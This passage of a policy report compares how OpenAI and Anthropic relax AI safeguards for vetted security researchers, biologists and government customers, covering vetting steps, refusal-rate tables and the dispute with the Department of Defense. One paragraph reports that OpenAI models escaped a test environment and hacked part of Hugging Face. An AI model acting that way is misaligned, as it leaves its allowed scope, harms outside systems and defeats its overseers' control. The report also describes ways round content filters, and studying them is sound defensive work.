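That stage came on 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse less security work. The model could also search compiled software for flaws without the source code, the kind of search that Fable's classifiers block for the public. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider program, and to offer the new model to those who accepted further vetting. The company said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective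 criteria and more automated checks.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's focus on verifying users with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. The difference has since shrunk. By June, both companies were moving towards selective access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, while OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for organisations it has approved.

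OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for defenders of critical infrastructure, and released the full version in June with its *Daybreak* (2026). On 10 August it reorganised the program into Blue and Red. Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, and covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development.

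Red needs its own models because some of OpenAI's safeguards are trained into the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the system-level checks around GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's general models, but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To measure the difference, OpenAI counted how often each model completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login.

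| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes anything for this kind of work. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A red team could use such a tool to show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could also use it to take over accounts. OpenAI built the test from the hardest kinds of requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

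Anthropic's tiers instead adjust the safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, and none includes a separate model trained to refuse less.

### What OpenAI asks of individuals and organisations

An individual can apply only for Blue, apart from a few exceptions that OpenAI doesn't take applications for. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. According to OpenAI, the steps are as follows:

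1. Turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message.
2. Register at least two secure sign-in methods, one of which must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard.
3. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Complete the identity check.
5. Choose which physical key to use for Daybreak, then wait for a decision.

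OpenAI requires a passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces a password) stored on a hardware key, so that nobody can copy it and a thief would need the key itself. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. The identity check includes a government ID and the kind of customer checks that banks make, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to get a key, and its later instructions gave them until 1 October. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to standard safeguards but keeps their ChatGPT account.

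The rule can lock out honest users. OpenAI warns that someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because its support staff can't bypass the setting.

Organisations follow a separate process, in which an administrator submits one application for both the API and OpenAI's own apps. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities and the work it plans to do. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last factor concerns the benefit of helping an applicant, *B* in the earlier decision rule, rather than the odds that the applicant is malicious. These criteria are broad, and applicants can tell much more easily what will count from Anthropic's list of acceptable certificates and registries.

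After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects before any safeguards loosen. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user also has to switch it on, and gets the standard refusals whenever it is off.

### Why the tier alone doesn't set the threshold

A Blue user who switches from one GPT-6 model to another can lose the looser safeguards. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI applied them like this:

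| Model | No Daybreak approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
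| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI treats Astra more strictly than the GPT-6 models in the top row, probably because of how dangerous it might be. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in the framework it uses to rate dangerous abilities. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra can still do defensive work. A stronger model raises the harm *H* from helping a malicious person, so a check that is good enough for GPT-6 Sol may not be good enough for Astra. OpenAI also limits GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red organisations because the model refuses so little, even though it rated the model below Critical.

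The middle row changed in late November. Until at least 21 November, Blue users got standard safeguards on Astra wherever they worked, and OpenAI said it was trying to extend the looser ones to them. By 30 November it had done so, but only for Blue users in organisations with Red approval. An independent malware analyst who passed every individual check therefore still gets more refusals from Astra than a Blue analyst at one of those organisations.

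GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, has the strictest conditions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 to develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's core software as a preview of what the new model can do. The company added identity and account checks, more monitoring, and more frequent contact between the model and OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk. API requests must also come from an internet address that OpenAI has approved.

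Some of these precautions concern the model's own behaviour, since verifying a customer's identity does not stop an AI agent from attacking the wrong system. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. OpenAI therefore put GPT-6 Cyber through a simulation of that incident during training, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the model should stay within the scope researchers set.

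### Selling outputs instead of access

A provider can also sell the model's results without giving customers access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards something harmful. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that.

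In Claude Security, a user picks a code repository and Mythos scans it for vulnerabilities. For each one, the user gets the type of weakness, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. They can then make the repair in Anthropic's coding tool, but that tool runs on whichever models the user's company already has access to, so the scan doesn't give anyone a way to prompt Mythos. According to Anthropic, the scans first ran on Mythos 5 and now run on Mythos 5.2.

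Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products. Under its Cyber Verification Program, an approved company can apply to offer a "managed service", in which its own staff use Claude and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It can also apply to offer a "constrained product", a defensive tool whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI has a similar partner program, and its Daybreak plugin for Codex can scan code continuously and prepare patches for review.

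This approach reaches many more people than vetting could, since the provider doesn't have to check that each person is trustworthy. It depends on the interface being as narrow as the provider intends, and even a narrow interface carries some risk. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning code that the customer owns, but a list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's code would be useful to an attacker. The approach also does little for people whose job is to prove that an attack works.

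### One flaw, two applicants

Suppose a software company runs a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to test its product and pays them for flaws they report. It has also hired a penetration-testing firm. An independent bug hunter and the firm, both with the company's permission, find the same flaw, and each wants a working exploit to show how serious it is.

At Anthropic, the bug hunter applies as an individual, through Defense Access. They need a passport or other government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, a description of their work and the basic security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Independent bounty work counts as internal use, so it needs no further approval. Defense Access covers validating a vulnerability, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. The hunter can therefore expect help confirming that the flaw is real, but may still be blocked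 when asking for code that takes full control of the program. Anthropic doesn't spell out where validation ends and exploit development begins.

A bug hunter who has set up a company might have a better chance of getting Red Team Access, because a recent CVE credit in the company's name meets the stated requirement for professional evidence. The company would also need the required security controls and an API or Enterprise account, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who meet the criteria. Without such a credit or an accreditation, the company would need two certified testers, which rules out a one-person company.

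The testing firm applies for Red Team Access with its legal name, address, registration number and a credential such as CREST accreditation. It also attests to the stricter controls, including background checks. The review should take two weeks but may take longer, and if the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime. Once approved, it can develop exploits for its own systems and for independent bug bounty research. Because the software company has hired it, this job needs a further approval as a managed service, which takes about a week. The firm explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. It can then write the exploit and report the results to the client. If it works for clients without this second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

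At OpenAI, the bug hunter buys a hardware key, passes the identity check and gets Blue. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives some idea of what that access allows. In a demonstration from May, the company asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote an exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked it to run the exploit against a live website, it declined, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

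The bug hunter might therefore get a demonstration that works in their own test environment, but probably not an attack on the live product. Even the demonstration is uncertain, because OpenAI made that comparison before it created Blue and now lists proof-of-concept exploits among the uses of Red. Blue will probably be of little help with an exploit that chains several flaws, given the 2.0% completion rate. The hunter also has to use a model such as GPT-6 Sol, because Astra keeps its standard safeguards for individuals.

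The firm can apply for Red and, if OpenAI approves it, use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which will probably write the exploit. The difficulty is again that the firm is working for a client. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but forbids extending Daybreak to customers or customer-facing work. It refers firms that serve clients to the partner program. OpenAI says that in this program, trained staff at the firm operate the model and customers receive the outcome. To apply, the firm fills in an interest form, and OpenAI decides whether the firm's work is a good fit.

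In both programs, the firm can get looser safeguards than the bug hunter for the same flaw, even if it has no better permission to test it. According to their published requirements, both companies check the applicant's record and how well the account is protected, but neither requires the hunter or an accredited firm to submit the permission for a particular test. They rely on approved users to attack only the systems they are allowed to.

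### Complaints and remedies

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Verification fixed this quickly for some of them. A researcher writing for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) said Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon.

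Approved users can still be blocked, often for mundane reasons such as an administrator not assigning the access or a user not switching Daybreak on. Other blocks are mistakes. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI says that a request may look offensive or too ambiguous to complete safely, and that some safeguards remain even under Red. It asks users to report wrongly blocked requests with the error message and a short description of the task. This description must leave out exploit targets and clients' confidential data, so support staff may have to judge the block without the details that would explain it.

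Retraining has loosened safeguards more than individual appeals could. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused them after they gained access to it. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which raised the completion rate on its advanced requests from 57.3% to 95.0%.

OpenAI says its support staff can't reverse a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, though some applicants can try again. It doesn't explain why it withholds the details. Telling people which check they failed would help a forger improve a fake application, but without that information honest applicants have to guess whether the problem was a blurry photo or something more serious. OpenAI has also removed Blue access from some individuals because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

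Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and they keep any lower tier they qualified for. It advises them to provide stronger evidence, or to check that they used the right account and type of verification. Neither company's guide gives the share of applicants rejected or the share of approved users' requests still blocked.

Other complaints concern what users give up for access. In late October, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that from the end of November it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train on their work and then compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

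## How do biologists get looser safeguards?

Anthropic opened its program for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, on 17 September 2026, five months after its program for security professionals. OpenAI offers biologists several routes. Both companies give approved researchers more help with dual-use biology, but neither allows anyone to work on weapons.

### Why biology differs from computer security

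A penetration test is a crime without permission from the system's owner. Biology has no equivalent permission, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. A provider therefore has to judge a biologist's work by its purpose, which people can lie about.

A request often doesn't reveal its purpose, as Anthropic's examples of live vaccines and captopril show. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a more recent example from the company's own tests, in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets, the first step in developing many drugs. One target was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which kills many of the people it infects. A protein that binds to that target might become a treatment, but the task involves virology and molecular design, and Fable's classifiers block both.

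The worst case is also far more harmful in biology. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital, but a contagious pathogen spreads by itself to people the attacker never targeted. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company wanted to block only the most dangerous misuses, such as those that could cause a pandemic, rather than every misuse that might kill people. A year later, Anthropic put strict biology safeguards on Fable 5, also because misuse could cause a catastrophe.

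Some likely attackers are also hard to screen out. Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A state can give an applicant a real laboratory, job and qualifications.

Finally, defenses against biological threats take longer to develop and deploy than software patches. If defenders get a hacking model first, they can fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker who finds the same flaws later gains much less. A new vaccine takes months at best to develop and test, and then has to reach people one by one. Early access still helps defenders in biology, but they need a much longer head start.

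Instructions for making a pathogen are harmless until someone with materials, equipment and skill carries them out, which gives biology one advantage over cybersecurity, where an exploit works as soon as someone runs it.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists without special access can lose useful capability when Fable falls back to an Opus model. In the protein-design test, nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's designs across 12 targets worked as binders, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Two outside organisations checked the designs in the laboratory.

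Anthropic made exceptions for some biologists before it had a formal program. In 2025 it gave some users models without the classifiers that restricted everyone else's outputs. It vetted these users manually, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information.

In August 2026 Anthropic enrolled the new program's first participants in partnership with the US government, and only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered cheaper plans and credits that month, but most biologists and chemists still had to use Opus-class models. Since September, life scientists have been able to apply for looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet.

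Approval for looser safeguards on Opus may help a biologist almost as much as access to Mythos, a more powerful model, at least for protein design. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a test that gives the model 24 hours to design new protein binders. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the older Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%.

The program offers Standard Use grants and High-risk Use grants. A High-risk Use grant covers a single project rather than a whole laboratory, so Anthropic can compare the requests with the project's stated purpose. If a team with a grant to study one toxin starts asking about a different one, the change is easier to notice.

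The grants loosen only the safeguards on biology, so a virologist who asks Mythos for an exploit should still be blocked.

It is less clear whether a biologist can join alone. In August Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was for "vetted individuals and organizations", but that phrase covered the cyber and life-science programs together. Its November page for Mythos 5.2 invites life-science researchers to apply but describes the model as available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models that need extra safeguards, likewise limits Mythos to approved partners. An independent bug hunter has a clearer route, because Anthropic's Defense Access is explicitly open to individuals.

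Biologists who use Mythos may also have to accept more record-keeping than they are used to. Anthropic's default 30-day retention applies to Mythos, and the company offers its temporary exception for Mythos 5.2 only to eligible customers in the cyber program. A drug company's prompts could include molecules it hasn't patented yet, so it has reason to care who holds the records.

### OpenAI's routes

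OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. An institution asks its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the institution's governance, its biosafety and security controls, and its intended use of the models.

Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks, the usage policies still apply, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. OpenAI calls this a conservative approach and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

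The service agreement makes this partly a commercial arrangement. It gives OpenAI a known customer with contractual obligations, but it isn't evidence that the customer's laboratory is safe. A well-run university laboratory can't use this route without an agreement, and even with one it still has to pass the other checks.

OpenAI's other routes are Trusted Access for Biology Research and GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model with its own program for biodefense (preparing for and responding to outbreaks and biological attacks). A separate biodefense program makes sense because faster work on vaccines or outbreak detection would benefit many people outside the laboratory, which raises *B* in the earlier decision rule.

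Both Anthropic, for its 2025 exemptions, and OpenAI, for its special access program, checked the organisation and its information security, but OpenAI also lists biosafety and the intended use. Good information security makes it harder for a thief to take over a researcher's account, but an organisation that has it could still be unfit to handle a pathogen. Biosafety controls, such as containment and staff training, make it less likely that something escapes from the laboratory.

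OpenAI names the subjects it considers in biology but not the documents or standards that would satisfy it, so applicants have little idea of what would be good enough. By contrast, a security firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access knows that a recent CVE credit or CREST accreditation will count.

### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose that the institutions where scientists work do much of the vetting. The title adapts "know your customer", the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. The proposal is mainly about biological design tools, which predict protein structures or generate new genetic and protein sequences. Its three tiers are layers of protection that apply together, unlike the access tiers in the cyber programs.

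**In Tier I, research institutions vouch for scientists.** A scientist applies through a university, hospital, company laboratory or other research institution, which confirms the scientist's identity and role and judges whether the proposed use is legitimate. The tool's provider keeps a list of institutions whose checks it accepts.

Even if an institution approved of someone, providers would refuse them if they were on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organisations or restricted companies, or if they had been convicted under biological weapons laws.

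The conditions an institution must meet would depend on how dangerous the tool is. A small protein model might be open to many kinds of institutions. For a tool that can design whole genomes, a provider might accept only institutions with proven oversight. It could look for a biosafety committee, a good compliance record or government-funded research that is already supervised.

A researcher without a suitable employer would need an institution to sponsor them. The institution could submit the request for a visiting scholar, a collaborator or an independent researcher after vetting the person and the project. It would then be responsible for continuing oversight, and any misuse would damage its standing with providers.

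**In Tier II, the provider screens outputs.** Software compares each generated sequence with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of hazardous functions. If it flags something that the user's stated purpose doesn't explain, the provider can freeze the output and have a person review it.

Suppose a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, but the reviewer sees that they fit the declared project and lets the work continue. If someone who signed up to analyse mitochondrial genomes generates similar sequences, the mismatch leads to a closer review. (Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, and they have a small genome of their own.)

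In Tier III, the provider monitors behaviour over time. One odd output may mean nothing, so the system adds up signals such as repeated flags, unusual patterns of access and work that drifts from the declared purpose. Once the total passes a threshold, a person reviews the account, and the software can't suspend anyone on its own.

The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools could lose access for all its researchers. Providers would also share lists of those they had banned, so that someone banned by one provider couldn't move to another.

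Feldman and colleagues argue that companies could start doing this voluntarily, using existing institutions and without new laws. They expect it to cause little extra trouble for scientists, who already need approval for grants and laboratory work.

An institution knows things a provider can't learn from a form, such as whether an applicant really works on influenza and whether the laboratory has the right containment. The penalty also gives the institution a reason to be careful. But it could discourage the institution from reporting a problem, since hundreds of colleagues might lose access as a result.

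Sponsorship has a related weakness, because the proposal treats an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk. A university has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger and a lot to lose, so it might refuse an honest one. The refusal would then mostly reflect the university's caution, and the provider should give it little weight.

The influenza example is also easier than many real cases. The reviewer catches the second user because the stated purpose was a poor cover story. A malicious scientist who really works on influenza vaccines could declare that project truthfully, and the reviewer would have a good reason to approve the flagged sequences. Comparing the sequences with the declared purpose wouldn't reveal the scientist's intent, though monitoring over time might.

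### Can content checks do the job alone?

Feldman and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that providers can't control biological risk just by inspecting content. Users can get around keyword filters by rewording. Comparison with known pathogens works only if a dangerous sequence resembles something already in the database, and design tools can produce sequences that don't. Current methods can't yet reliably predict whether a new sequence will be toxic or cause disease.

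This argument is strong for tools that generate sequences but weaker for chatbots, because people often have to explain in words what they want. A classifier can recognise a request to grow a known pathogen without predicting how an unknown protein will behave. Better classifiers can also reduce the burden on honest users without vetting anyone, as Anthropic's August update did.

*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes prototype safeguards for language models used in scientific research. One setting caught 60% of harmful material and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless material. A stricter setting resisted jailbreaks better but produced more false positives.

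Suppose a content check with those error rates screened the million requests in the earlier example, of which 100 were malicious. It would catch 60 of those and miss 40. It would also flag about 67,000 honest requests, or more than 1,100 for each malicious one caught. Anyone reviewing every flag would spend nearly all their time on honest users.

The check would still be useful. A request it doesn't flag is less likely to be malicious, so the provider can help with somewhat riskier things. The table combines this check with the invented vetting check from the earlier example, which 80% of honest people and 8% of malicious people passed. The last column gives the largest harm, as a multiple of the benefit *B*, at which the provider should still help.

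| What the provider knows | Odds of malice | Help if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9,999 | 9,999 × *B* |
| The content check raised no flag | about 1 to 23,000 | 23,000 × *B* |
| The user passed vetting | 1 to 99,990 | 99,990 × *B* |
| Both | about 1 to 233,000 | 233,000 × *B* |

With these figures, a content check alone is enough for requests whose potential harm is up to about 23,000 times the benefit. The limit is higher for vetting alone, and higher still for the two together. So the claim is right only for the more dangerous requests. If the content check missed only 4% of malicious requests, with the same false-positive rate, its limit without vetting would rise to about 233,000 times the benefit.

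The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. A vetted virologist's legitimate work involves pathogens, so it will trigger far more flags than the average user's. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of misuse by a virologist than by someone who claims to study mitochondria, which is a good reason to consider the declared purpose.

Vetting isn't enough on its own either, and the proposal by Feldman and colleagues keeps content screening as its second tier. An identity check at the start would miss a researcher whose intentions change later. Monitoring might detect the misuse, but without verified names there would be nobody to hold responsible.

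### How much danger do the restrictions prevent?

This friction is worthwhile only if the models would otherwise help someone cause serious harm. Such help is usually called "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Two pieces of evidence from 2026 seem to conflict.

In February, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. In August, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person couldn't find anywhere else.

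The models were about a year apart, and AI models can improve a lot in that time. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on the scientific research benchmark Terminal-Bench-Science, and that Fable 5.1, released less than three months later, scored 52.6%. The benchmark doesn't measure the ability to make weapons, but the increase is a good reason not to assume that a result for mid-2025 models still holds.

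The users also differed. A novice may fail in the lab because of poor technique, which written advice does little to fix. A trained scientist already has the technique and may be stuck on a harder problem, such as how to design a molecule or why an experiment keeps failing. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Such help is most useful to someone who can act on it, and Anthropic is also concerned about state weapons programs.

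The two also measured different things. Hong and colleagues observed what physical work people managed to do. Anthropic's tests of the later Mythos 5.1 included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automated evaluations, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. Such tests can show that a model has useful knowledge and plans well. They are weaker evidence that someone could finish the physical work, so a company that relies on them might overestimate the danger.

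The lack of a significant difference in the trial also doesn't mean that the models had no effect, because a trial of 153 novices could easily miss a moderate one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the novices had AI help and that 10% of the others completed some difficult task. Even if the help doubled the success rate to 20%, a trial of that size would more often than not find no significant difference.

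So both findings can be true. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it offers much less reassurance about skilled people using late-2026 models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in its safety policy, and kept the same safeguards.

This makes access programs for biologists difficult to judge. They admit people with training, equipment and a laboratory because those people can do the most good with the help, but they could also do the most harm with it. A trial with novices can't show how safe it is to loosen safeguards for trained biologists.

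## Can a contract change what an AI will refuse?

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic did not yet have a formal program for biologists. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

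The usage policy probably allowed the CDC's work all along, and the safeguards got in the way. An agreement between an AI company and a customer can change either of these, and it can also change the monitoring:

- **Permitted uses** are what the customer may do with the model under the provider's rules.
- **Technical safeguards** are the trained refusals and classifiers that decide what the model will actually do.
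- **Monitoring** covers which records exist, who holds them and who looks at them.

A contract that permits a new use doesn't by itself remove a block, because only the technical safeguards set the refusal threshold directly. The table gives current examples from Anthropic and from Microsoft's *Limited access*, which explains who can change the safeguards on AI models that Microsoft sells through its cloud service, Azure.

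| What changes | Example | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anthropic's exceptions to its usage policy | Certain government customers |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic's verification programs | Applicants who pass vetting |
| Technical safeguards | Microsoft's modified content filters | Approved customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program |
| Monitoring | Anthropic's zero data retention | Business customers that Anthropic approves |
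| Monitoring | Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | The same groups as for its filters, with a separate form |

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree on different use restrictions with "certain governmental customers". The restrictions must fit the customer's public mission and legal authorities, and Anthropic must judge that they, together with the applicable safeguards, are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

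Anthropic makes that judgment, and the clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. It also doesn't list any prohibition that Anthropic could never relax. The published policy has no equivalent clause for companies. A bank might negotiate different monitoring, but the policy doesn't offer it an exception to the rules on use.

In 2024 Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military action. The policy's other restrictions still applied, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

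By January 2026 the exceptions went further for the Department of Defense, which had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a person making the decision.

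Claude Gov also had different technical safeguards. It had no classifiers that could block a request, only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The model might still refuse something because of its training, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans and relied on the department to keep its word.

Many of these details come from court filings. The public can learn from the usage policy that exceptions may exist, but not which agencies have them, what each contract allows or why Anthropic considered the protections adequate. Outsiders can test the commercial model, but they won't learn much from the results about a government version with different safeguards.

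### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

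In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

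Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the department had been worth up to $200 million over two years.

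Hegseth argued that elected authorities should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer's practical concern is that the military can't plan with confidence if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

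Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that military decisions belong to the department and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written to address some of what AI makes possible.

Under the earlier decision rule, vetting the customer lowers the odds that the user is malicious, but it doesn't resolve the concern about reliability, because an honest officer with a lawful order would still have an unreliable weapon. The department could reply that it can judge reliability itself, since it and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it.

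The government has a better answer on surveillance, because Congress can close any gap in the law and nobody elected Anthropic to do so. But until Congress acts, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits any surveillance the law doesn't prohibit.

Calling one supplier's refusal a "veto" overstates it when the customer can go to another supplier. The word would be fairer if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, because AI companies would then be deciding together what the military could do.

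Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that other model-makers had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. A company can accept all lawful uses in a contract and still keep some technical safeguards, so outsiders can't tell from the agreement alone what its models will refuse.

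OpenAI's public rules were already closer to what the department wanted. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", wording that might permit lawful monitoring. Anthropic's rules on domestic surveillance had fewer exceptions.

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was also starting to deploy advanced models tuned for military use.

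In the dispute, one of the world's most powerful customers couldn't get Anthropic to drop two restrictions, even with billions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk, but it could get the terms it wanted from competitors. One company's refusal therefore protects the public only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or have limits of their own.

The exceptions that the department did get from Anthropic are hard to classify as either bought or earned. Anthropic knew the department's identity and legal powers, and the department accepted two duties, but Anthropic couldn't check whether it kept them. It was the department that formally vetted Anthropic, spending 18 months on the process before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance.

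### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different procurement laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

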